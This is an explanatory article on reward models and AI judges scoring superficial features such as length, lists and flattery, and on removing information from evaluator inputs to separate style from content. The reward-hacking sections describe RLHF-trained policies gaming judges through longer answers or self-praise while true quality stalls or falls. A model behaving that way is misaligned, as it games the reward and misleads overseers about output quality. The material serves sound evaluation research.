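# Removing information on purpose to separate style from content in reward models and AI judges

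## Background: how reward models and AI judges come to score superficial features

Reward models and AI judges are learned evaluators, meaning trained models that score or compare the outputs of other AI systems. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. An AI judge is a language model that follows instructions to grade a response, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or to pick the better of two. Developers use both to train language models and to rank finished ones. Their scores depend partly on features that should not matter, such as how long a response is, whether it has bullet points, and which model's writing habits it resembles.

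One remedy is to hide the content of a response from part of the system, for instance by masking or shuffling its words, so that this part can learn only the superficial signal. Researchers then measure that signal or subtract it. Related methods remove the superficial signal from the evaluator itself.

### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. In the usual design, the network reads the prompt and response as one sequence, and a small added layer turns its internal state at the last token into a score (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026, *AdaJudge*).

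The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The labels come from several sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 19,600 pairs of long answers that human annotators had compared, 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 40,000 synthetic pairs in which prompting alone made one response worse than the other. Collections have since grown much larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators with search engines and code execution checked a small part, and language models and earlier reward models used those labels to guide the filtering of the rest.

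Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the loss for the pair is $-\log P$. Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The difference is 1, the probability 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training pushes much harder on that pair. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because only the difference counts.

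The label records which response won but not why, so a reward model can lower its training loss by relying on any feature that differs between the two responses and correlates with the label.

### Content, style and nuisance features

Content here means the features of a response that should determine its score for the task. A nuisance feature predicts the label in the training data but should not determine the score. Which features should determine the score depends on the task, so we cannot distinguish content from nuisance features from the data alone.

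Style is a looser term for how a response is written, including its length, layout, tone and vocabulary. It is often a nuisance, but not always. A user who asks for two sentences has made length part of the content. An answer may also be longer because it is more complete, which is why Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length can be legitimate. Some nuisance features have little to do with style, such as agreement with a user's false claim.

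In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature grew stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same. Three people then judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. They differed only about 15% of the time for list formatting, even though the models very often scored the list version higher. Treating lists as a nuisance and removing their influence would therefore have removed something these readers mostly liked.

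### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong bias

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal's work showing that annotators favour the longer of two responses in 56–63% of pairs, depending on the public dataset, which makes length a weak cue. If the rate were 60%, for example, a reward model that could see only which response was longer would do best by scoring the longer one $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher. This would reduce its average loss from 0.693 (pure guessing) to 0.673. The gain is small, but length is much easier to compute from a text than whether a proof is valid.

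Reward models learn a stronger preference for length than the imbalance in their training data would suggest. In the 2023 experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for the human-labelled answers, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for the synthetic dialogues. When they rebalanced the human-labelled pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation vanished and accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original model seems to have learned little besides length.

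Length is the best-studied of several such features. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that a reward model developed a significant formatting bias even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training set.

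AI judges have similar problems even when nobody has trained them on a particular preference dataset. The three commercial models that Bharadwaj's group tested as judges in 2025 picked the more flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews findings that judges also respond to the order of the answers, to verbosity, and to whether they or a model of the same family wrote the text. It also notes that family bias is hard to measure because a model from the judge's own family may actually have written the better answer.

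### Reward hacking

These biases do more damage when a developer trains a model to raise the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the evaluator scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to get higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Reward hacking occurs when this training raises an imperfect score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

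Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ noise. Hacking is then a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Normally nobody can observe the two terms separately, so they built a setting where they could. One judge graded responses as usual, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. In six of eight combinations of dataset and feature, the total kept climbing while the ordinary grade levelled off or fell. With the self-praise bonus, a small model trained on medical questions ended at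 36.1 on a health benchmark. It had started at 42.8, and training without the bonus took it to 47.4.

In those runs, hacking on the instruction-following dataset began at step 116 for favoured words, 301 for a fixed format and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared much less often in good answers. The policy seems to find a bias more easily when the bias is positively correlated with quality, which is also when the two are hardest to separate.

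Older RLHF results show how much a policy can gain from length alone. Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bands of similar length and measured how much of the reward gain remained within each band. On the human-labelled question answering task, 2% remained. Nearly all the rest came from longer answers, whose average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length, the policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% with the real reward model. AI judges made those comparisons and may also favour length. The problem persists with stronger evaluators. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still lists exploiting writing style, especially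 length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

### Which biases remain in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small, earlier-generation language model. They rechecked three biases and found that all three were still present.

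| Reward model | Picks the correct answer over a wrong one: concise (%) | The same, with the correct answer padded (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure (points) | Sides with a user's wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
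| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones, first leaving the correct solution at its ordinary length (about 170 words) and then padding it to about 480. DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer answers. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lose between 7 and 25 points when the correct solution is padded. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Yet on a broad benchmark, the same four models still give higher scores to longer responses overall, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A raw correlation mixes the effect of length with the effect of any better content in the longer answers, so Fein and colleagues define the bias as the difference in reward that length causes when correctness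 is held fixed.

To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this hedge to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the models mostly preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions the reward model could get right unaided and then had the user suggest a wrong answer. Even the best model preferred the user's answer about a quarter of the time.

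Fein and colleagues also report two biases that had not been described in reward models before, toward certain answer positions and toward the style of particular models. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, moving the correct option between A and D made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the rest, though on a general knowledge test the newer models varied by only 1 to 5. To test for model style, they computed how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in absolute size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is the least secure of the five findings, since the test does not hold quality fixed and text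 typical of that model may be better. By deleting a direction from the reward model's internal representation, they could largely correct the biases for length, hedging and, in some models, position, but not those for sycophancy or model style.

### RM-Bench: easy, normal and hard comparisons

Much of the work on debiasing reports results on the benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a good response and a bad one. For most prompts the same language model wrote both, so its general style doesn't reveal which is better. In one example the bad response differs by a single word, explaining Schrödinger's cat by quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model of the time scored the two responses at 4.47 and 4.48, and gave 4.66 to a longer version of the bad one.

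Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the good response with each style of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which are divided into three groups.

- **Easy**: the good response is also the longer or more formatted one.
- **Normal**: both have the same style.
- **Hard**: the bad response is the longer or more formatted one.

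A reward model that scored only length and formatting would get 100% on easy, 0% on hard and about 50% on normal. One that scored only content would do equally well on all three. The gap between easy and hard therefore roughly measures how much style affects the score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
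| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The model in the top row had the best overall result in 2024, but it does worse than chance on hard comparisons. Curated data have since closed most of the gap for the best models, but it remains wide for others. The uncorrected reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on an older public dataset, scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4.

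RM-Bench is an imperfect test of style alone because its concise versions are summaries, which leave out some content. It also covers only two nuisance features. The model in the bottom row, Skywork-Llama-8B, was also in Fein's tests, where padding, hedging and a user's wrong suggestion all still shifted its choices.

### What hiding information is for, and where to do it

One use of blinding is to measure nuisance features. The tests above require someone to think of a feature first and then write matched responses that differ only in that feature, but training a blinded model requires neither step. The model is trained on a blinded view, which is an input or internal representation with selected information removed so that the model can learn only nuisance features. Many papers call this a bias-only model. If it picks the chosen response in 65% of pairs, that much of the labelling can be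 predicted without content, even if nobody has identified the features responsible. If some content survives in the view, the measurement overstates the bias.

The other purpose is to correct for the nuisance. A developer can subtract the blinded model's score from the main evaluator's, give less weight to pairs the blinded model already predicts, or train the two together so that the main evaluator learns what the blinded one has not explained (a product of experts). Leaked content does more harm in correction than in measurement, because the correction may remove that content along with the style. A developer can also do the reverse and blind the main evaluator to the nuisance.

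One can remove information from the input, the representation or the training signal. At the input, one can delete the prompt, mask words or scramble their order before the text reaches any model. In the representation, one can edit or constrain the vectors inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this when it tries to separate the factors that should drive the reward from the spurious ones. In the training signal, the developer leaves the text and network intact and changes what the model learns from each pair. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang et al.) gives every training pair a new weight based on its estimated effect on the easy, normal and hard losses of RM-Bench. Retraining with those weights raised hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%, as the reward model relied less on style.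 The model did not get better at recognising content, since normal accuracy, where style cannot help, slipped from 70.6% to 69.1%.

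## What a blinded view must lose and what it must keep

Suppose a developer replaces every word in a preference pair with the same placeholder and trains a model on what is left. The model can count placeholders but cannot read anything. If it still picks the chosen response in 60% of pairs, length seems to be the only explanation, and correcting for its prediction should give an evaluator that scores content. This reasoning has four steps:

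1. The blinded view contains no content.
2. It still contains the nuisance features.
3. Whatever a model predicts from the view therefore comes from the nuisance features.
4. Correcting the main evaluator for that prediction therefore leaves content.

*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) derives conditions under which the argument holds. The paper studies image and sentence classifiers, but the mathematics also applies to reward models if we treat the input as a prompt with two responses and the label as the winning response.

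### A setting in which only the nuisance changes

Write $y$ for the label, $x$ for the input, $x^*$ for its content and $z$ for its nuisance features. Puli and colleagues assume that the training data and all later data come from one family of distributions:

$$p_D(y,z,x^*,x)=p(y,x^*)\;p_D(z\mid y)\;p(x\mid z,x^*).$$

Only the middle factor has the subscript $D$, so members of the family differ only in how the nuisance relates to the label. They share the same relation between content and label, and the same way of combining content and nuisance into an input. In photographs, for example, a cow's shape goes with the label "cow" in every member, but a grass background does so only in some. With preference pairs, one member might be a pool of annotators who choose the longer response 60% of the time, and another a pool who choose it 45% of the time. The family comes from *Out-of-distribution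 Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which notes that a predictor fitted to one member can do worse on another than a predictor that ignores the input.

The remedy is to train on a version of the data in which the nuisance $z$ and the label $y$ are independent, called the nuisance-randomised distribution and written $p_\perp$. One can build it by weighting each training example by $p(y)/p_{tr}(y\mid z)$, where $tr$ marks the training data. If the longer response won 60 of 100 pairs, each of those 60 gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and each of the other 40 gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The weights in each group then add up to 50, so length alone no longer helps predict the winner. Among predictors with the same expected error on every member of the family, the one learned from $p_\perp$ has the lowest error.

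To compute these weights, a developer needs to know $z$. When nobody has listed or labelled the nuisance features, the developer can instead use the blinded model's probability for the label given the blinded view.

### Why the labels cannot reveal the nuisance

Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that no algorithm can work out from the labelled pairs alone which features are nuisances for every family of data distributions. For any algorithm, there is a family where some predictor is 90% accurate on every distribution, yet the algorithm, trained on one distribution, does no better than chance on another.

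The proof uses two small families. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two entries, each also +1 or −1. In family A, the first entry is content and agrees with the label 90% of the time in every member. The second entry is the nuisance and agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, which differs between members. In family B, the two entries swap roles.

Suppose the training data come from the member with $\rho = 0.9$. Each entry agrees with the label 90% of the time, so the two families produce identical data and no algorithm can tell them apart. Only sixteen rules turn two such entries into a label, and Puli and colleagues check them all. Copying the first entry is the only rule that does better than chance on every member of family A. In family B the first entry is the nuisance, and the rule is wrong every time in the member with $\rho = 0$. An algorithm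 that does well on one family must therefore fail somewhere in the other.

This is a worst-case result, and on a given dataset an algorithm may happen to favour the right feature. To do so reliably, it needs extra information about which feature is right. Some methods get this information from labels for the nuisance, and others from several datasets in which the nuisance behaves differently. Blinding relies on the developer's knowledge of the content. For example, a developer who scrambles the words of a response to hide its content assumes that the content lies in the word order.

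Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, similarly concludes that nobody can meaningfully define a spurious feature without knowledge of the task. In a restaurant review that says "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive rating. Replacing "pizza" usually leaves the rating unchanged, while replacing "amazing" can reverse it, but the correlations do not show this difference. A word can also affect the rating without correlating with it. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use negation, neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the rating, although changing either can reverse it.

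### The two conditions

Let $T(x,\delta)$ be the blinded view, where $\delta$ is any randomness in the transformation, such as the order of a shuffle. Puli and colleagues call $T$ a semantic corruption if, for every member of the family,

$$T(x,\delta)\;\perp\;x^*\;\mid\;z.$$

In other words, to someone who already knows the nuisance features, the view gives no further information about content.

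The condition has to be "given the nuisance" because content and style are usually correlated. Suppose that the response with better content wins 90% of pairs, the longer response wins 60%, and the two are unrelated once we know which response won. The longer response then has the better content in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of pairs, so a model given only length can predict which response has the better content 58% of the time, even though no content has leaked. A prediction that "comes from the nuisance" can therefore still be correlated with content. Under $p_\perp$ the correlation is gone, and a semantic corruption gives no information about content.

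A view can meet this condition and still be useless. A blank page does. Puli and colleagues therefore add a requirement about the nuisance, which must hold in the training data:

$$y\;\perp\;z\;\mid\;T(x,\delta).$$

Giving a model the actual nuisance features in addition to the view would not help it predict the label. The view only needs to keep the details of style that help predict the label.

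When both conditions hold,

$$p_{tr}(y\mid T)=p_{tr}(y\mid T,z)=p_{tr}(y\mid z).$$

The first equality holds if the view keeps the nuisance, and the second holds if it loses the content. The blinded model then gives exactly the probability needed for the weights, without anyone having measured the nuisance.

Puli and colleagues give a small example that meets both conditions. The input is three numbers of equal magnitude, one with the opposite sign to the other two. The label is the position of that number, and the nuisance is the shared value of the other two. Shuffling the numbers removes the information about position but leaves the shared value easy to recover.

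### What an imperfect view costs

Real views meet neither condition exactly. Proposition 1 bounds the resulting error. Let $p_T$ be the training data reweighted with the blinded model's probabilities instead of the true nuisance-based ones. Then

$$\lVert p_\perp(y,x)-p_T(y,x)\rVert_1\le m\,\epsilon,$$

where

$$\epsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\big|p_{tr}(y\mid T)-p_{tr}(y\mid z)\big|^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{p_\perp}\big[p_{tr}(y\mid T)^{-2}\big]\le m^2.$$

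The left-hand side adds up the differences between the dataset the developer wanted and the one the correction produces. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. The quantity $\epsilon$ is the typical gap between the probability the blinded model gives the actual label and the probability the nuisance alone would justify. The quantity $m$ measures how extreme the weights can become. The correction divides by the blinded model's probability, so a pair whose actual label gets a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 25. In the proof, the difference between the two sets of weights is a fraction with the gap on top and the blinded model's probability underneath, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the two parts separately.

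The table applies the formulas to the invented pairs above, where the response with better content wins 90% of the time and the longer response wins 60% of the time. It shows how often the winner has each feature after reweighting, for four kinds of view.

| What the blinded view shows | Better content wins (%) | Longer response wins (%) | $\epsilon$ | $m$ | Bound $m\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
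| Pure noise | 90 | 60 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Length only (a perfect cut) | 90 | 50 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Everything (no blinding) | 50 | 50 | 0.40 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Content only | 50 | 60 | 0.41 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

If the blinded view is pure noise, the blinded model can only predict 50% for every pair, so all weights equal 1 and the data, including their length bias, don't change. The perfect cut removes the advantage of length without changing the advantage of content, even though length predicts content 58% of the time.

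If the view shows everything, the blinded model learns from content too, and the correction cancels whatever it has learned. The reweighted labels are then independent of the whole input, so the main evaluator has nothing to learn. In practice the damage is smaller, presumably because a trained model only approximates the probabilities used for reweighting. When Puli and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds, accuracy on a test set with reversed backgrounds was below 70%, compared with nearly 87% when the view showed shuffled image patches and 68% with no correction. The worst view shows content and hides length, because the correction then cancels the content and leaves an evaluator that can learn only to prefer longer responses.

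A blinded view that leaks content trains the evaluator to ignore that content. This is worse than losing the nuisance, which makes the correction ineffective but leaves the evaluator roughly unchanged. A developer who is unsure how much to remove before a correction should therefore probably remove too much rather than too little.

A developer can't use the bound to measure how good a particular view is, because estimating $\epsilon$ requires labels for the nuisance, and blinding is meant for cases without such labels. Puli and colleagues instead chose the strength of each transformation by its results on validation data. In several of their experiments, that data depended on knowledge of the nuisance, such as labels marking which examples contained it, so their conditions were somewhat easier than those facing a developer without that knowledge.

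### Content that a model can reconstruct

The definition of a semantic corruption covers all the information in the view, including what only a capable model can extract. A person who inspects the view may therefore wrongly conclude that the content is gone.

Multiple-choice tests show how this happens. A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes infer the question from them, so it isn't limited to superficial cues such as one option being longer than the rest. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most frequent answer. The researchers then asked the models to guess the missing question and answer their own guess. For one model on a science benchmark, they examined 43 cases in which this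 produced the right answer and one of the options did answer the guessed question. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

Newer models seem to do this more reliably. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with twelve models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on school science questions that it could not see. They also read the models' written reasoning. Some of it was as shallow as expected, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But models also recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones and guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong. These benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, and written reasoning is not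 a perfect record of how a model reached its answer. Still, a model that recovers the question and then answers it is using content, so it would be a mistake to count its success as bias.

Preference data carry the same risk, because a response often reveals its prompt. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted annotators' choices from numerical summaries of the texts and found that including the prompt did not improve the predictions. They suggest that the responses already imply the important details, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome under $1,000. How much a view hides therefore depends on the model that receives it as well as on the transformation. From the same text, a small network may recover nothing about the request while a large language model can reconstruct most of it.

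### Nuisances that the view loses

Data can still be biased when a blinded model performs at chance, because some nuisance features exist only in the relation between two parts of the input and disappear when either part is hidden.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets in which a trivial pattern in the full input gave away the label, but no model restricted to part of the input could detect it. They then looked for such patterns in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had classed some SNLI examples as "hard" because a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. When Feng and colleagues gave that model a few trivial patterns from the first sentence, it solved 15% of the hard examples.

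In preference data, agreement with a user's false claim is one such nuisance. A model that isn't given the claim can't detect whether a response agrees with it, unless the response repeats the claim. A correction based on that model would leave most of the sycophancy in place, even if it removed all the length bias.

### Nuisances that content depends on

The last step of the argument assumes that content remains usable once the nuisance is gone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that this depends on the kind of nuisance. They define two probabilities for a feature and a label:

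- **Necessity**: among examples that have both the feature and the label, the probability that the label would change if the feature did.
- **Sufficiency**: among examples that have neither, the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. The director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive rating, so a model can safely ignore it. The word "not" is also insufficient, since it appears in both praise and complaints, but it is often necessary. Without it, nobody can tell whether "the differential will not grow" contradicts another sentence.

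Joshi and colleagues compared irrelevant and necessary features by erasing them from the internal representation of a language model trained on sentence pairs. Erasing an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data, hardly changed the model's accuracy. Erasing the word overlap between the two sentences, a necessary feature, greatly reduced it. Balancing the training data so that word overlap no longer predicted the label by itself removed less information, because the model still represented the overlap and could use it in combination with other features.

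Length is irrelevant to whether a proof is valid, but an evaluator needs it when the user has set a limit. Reweighting pairs by length removes the benefit of a general preference for long responses and still lets the evaluator learn to compare length with the request. An evaluator that cannot represent length cannot check whether a response meets the limit.

### Whether preference data fit the assumptions

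In Puli's family, nuisance and content are unrelated once the label is known. Two papers on reward models make similar assumptions. The theoretical analysis in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt and the intention behind it. Length often violates both assumptions, because a more complete answer tends to be longer and a request for an essay calls for more words than a request for a date. Correcting for length may then also remove credit for completeness.

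The order of events is also a problem. Annotators read finished responses, so a response's length influences its label rather than resulting from it. If annotators like long responses, a long one can win with weaker content than a short one would need. Length and content quality are then negatively related among the winners, which the family rules out.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as content, and they mostly do so by definition. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives response length and stylistic bias as examples of factors that do not causally influence the true reward. *RRM* (2024) separates "contextual signals" from "context-free artifacts". Lu and colleagues equate content with the prompt's intention and estimate it by training a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. They assume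 that the easier the reconstruction is, the more closely the response addresses the prompt.

That definition fails for harmful requests. A safe refusal may reveal little about the request, so it looks off-topic, while a dangerous answer looks relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off their signal when the chosen response looks much less relevant than the rejected one. The fix is reasonable, but it means the annotators' labels override the definition of content when the two disagree.

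The family also requires content to relate to the label in the same way everywhere. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning in seven preference datasets, with length held constant. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, often because users preferred the harmful answer. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Annotators can also disagree within one dataset. In one dataset, responses in paragraphs did much worse than bulleted ones overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred the paragraphs.

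Verbosity relates to the label more consistently than the refusal of dangerous requests does. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly three datasets reward various traits, with positive values for traits that annotators favour, and verbosity scored 0.34, 0.26 and 0.16. If content were defined as whatever relates consistently to the label, verbosity would fit that definition better than refusing a dangerous request. A developer therefore cannot determine what the evaluator should reward in open-ended conversation by comparing datasets, and has to decide that before choosing what to hide. Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, where a stable relation between content and label is easier to defend.

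## Masking: hiding the prompt, the content words or part of the response

Masking is the simplest way to make a blinded view. A developer deletes part of the input or replaces it with placeholders, then trains a model on the rest. The developer chooses what to delete by guessing where the content is. Researchers have hidden the prompt, the words that carry the topic, the later part of each response and, at the extreme, everything except a few statistics.

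### Hiding the premise: hypothesis-only baselines

The technique became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI dataset. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label that describes how they relate. A model given only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always guessing the most common label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of words and adjacent word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where the same strategy would score about 35%.

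The cause was how crowd workers had written the data. They saw a photo caption and had to write one hypothesis for each label, and many took shortcuts. To contradict the caption, they added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping. To write something merely possible, they added a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences longer. To write something implied, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", as the worked example in their instructions did.

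Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural model on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset with automatically generated hypotheses, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%).

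The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on data written by three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

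### Splitting a reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the premise, and reward model training does little to make the model use it. Each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can reduce its loss by scoring the responses on their own. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested this on a published reward model with 8 billion parameters by replacing the prompts of its training pairs with random prompts from the same dataset. The differences in reward between the paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

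They then divide the reward into two parts,

$$r(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+r_2(y),$$

where the prompt-free reward $r_2$ depends only on the response and the prompt-related reward $r_1$ is the remainder. They work with the gap $\Delta r = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ and split it in the same way.

Averaging a response's reward over many prompts is not a reliable way to compute $r_2$. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts need not be on the same scale. Mao and colleagues give an example in which response A scores a million and B scores 0 on one prompt in a thousand, while A scores 0 and B scores 1 on all the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B wins on 99.9% of prompts.

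Preference probabilities are comparable across prompts, so the researchers average those instead. They define the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ as the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12 .$$

Once this number is subtracted, the two responses have the same remaining reward on average, and one scores higher than the other only when a particular prompt is given.

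The equation comes from an argument about information. The preferences from $r_1$ should share no information with the model's average preference over prompts, and those from $r_2$ should contain no information about the model's preferences beyond that average. A useless solution also meets both conditions by making one part infinitely large and the other infinitely negative, so that neither preference ever varies. Mao and colleagues therefore also require the preferences from $r_1$ to vary as much as possible, and they prove that the equation gives the best solution.

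The left-hand side falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search can solve for $\Delta r_2$. The algorithm tries the midpoint of an interval, then searches the upper half if the average probability is above one half and the lower half if it is below, and repeats. It requires only the reward model's scores under swapped prompts and no second model.

Suppose the chosen response leads by 4 under its own prompt and by 1 under each of two others, with all three prompts weighted equally. The search gives a prompt-free gap of 1.84, which leaves a prompt-related gap of 2.16. If the lead under its own prompt were 100, the prompt-free gap would rise only to 2.10, while the plain average would rise from 2 to 34.

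Ideally, each prompt's weight should be proportional to how likely the prompt was to produce these two responses, which a developer can compute with access to the language model that wrote them. For datasets without that access, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among the sampled prompts. The developer chooses $p$, so the size of the prompt-free part depends partly on that choice. If $p=1$, the entire gap counts as prompt-free.

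### Training with the prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to choose which pairs to train on. They don't use the prompt-related reward as the final score, because the true reward may not be a simple sum of two parts. At each step, they compute the prompt-free gap between the chosen and the rejected response with the current reward model. If the gap is below a threshold, the model trains on the pair. Otherwise the pair goes back into the dataset for later, up to a limited number of times. To set the threshold, the algorithm divides the gaps in each batch into a low and a high cluster and keeps a moving average of the boundary.

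If the gap is high, the model already prefers the chosen response without the prompt, so more training on that pair would strengthen this tendency. If the gap is negative, the tendency favours the wrong response, and training on the pair weakens it.

The researchers tested the method on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training (%) | With selection (%) |
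|---|---|---|---|
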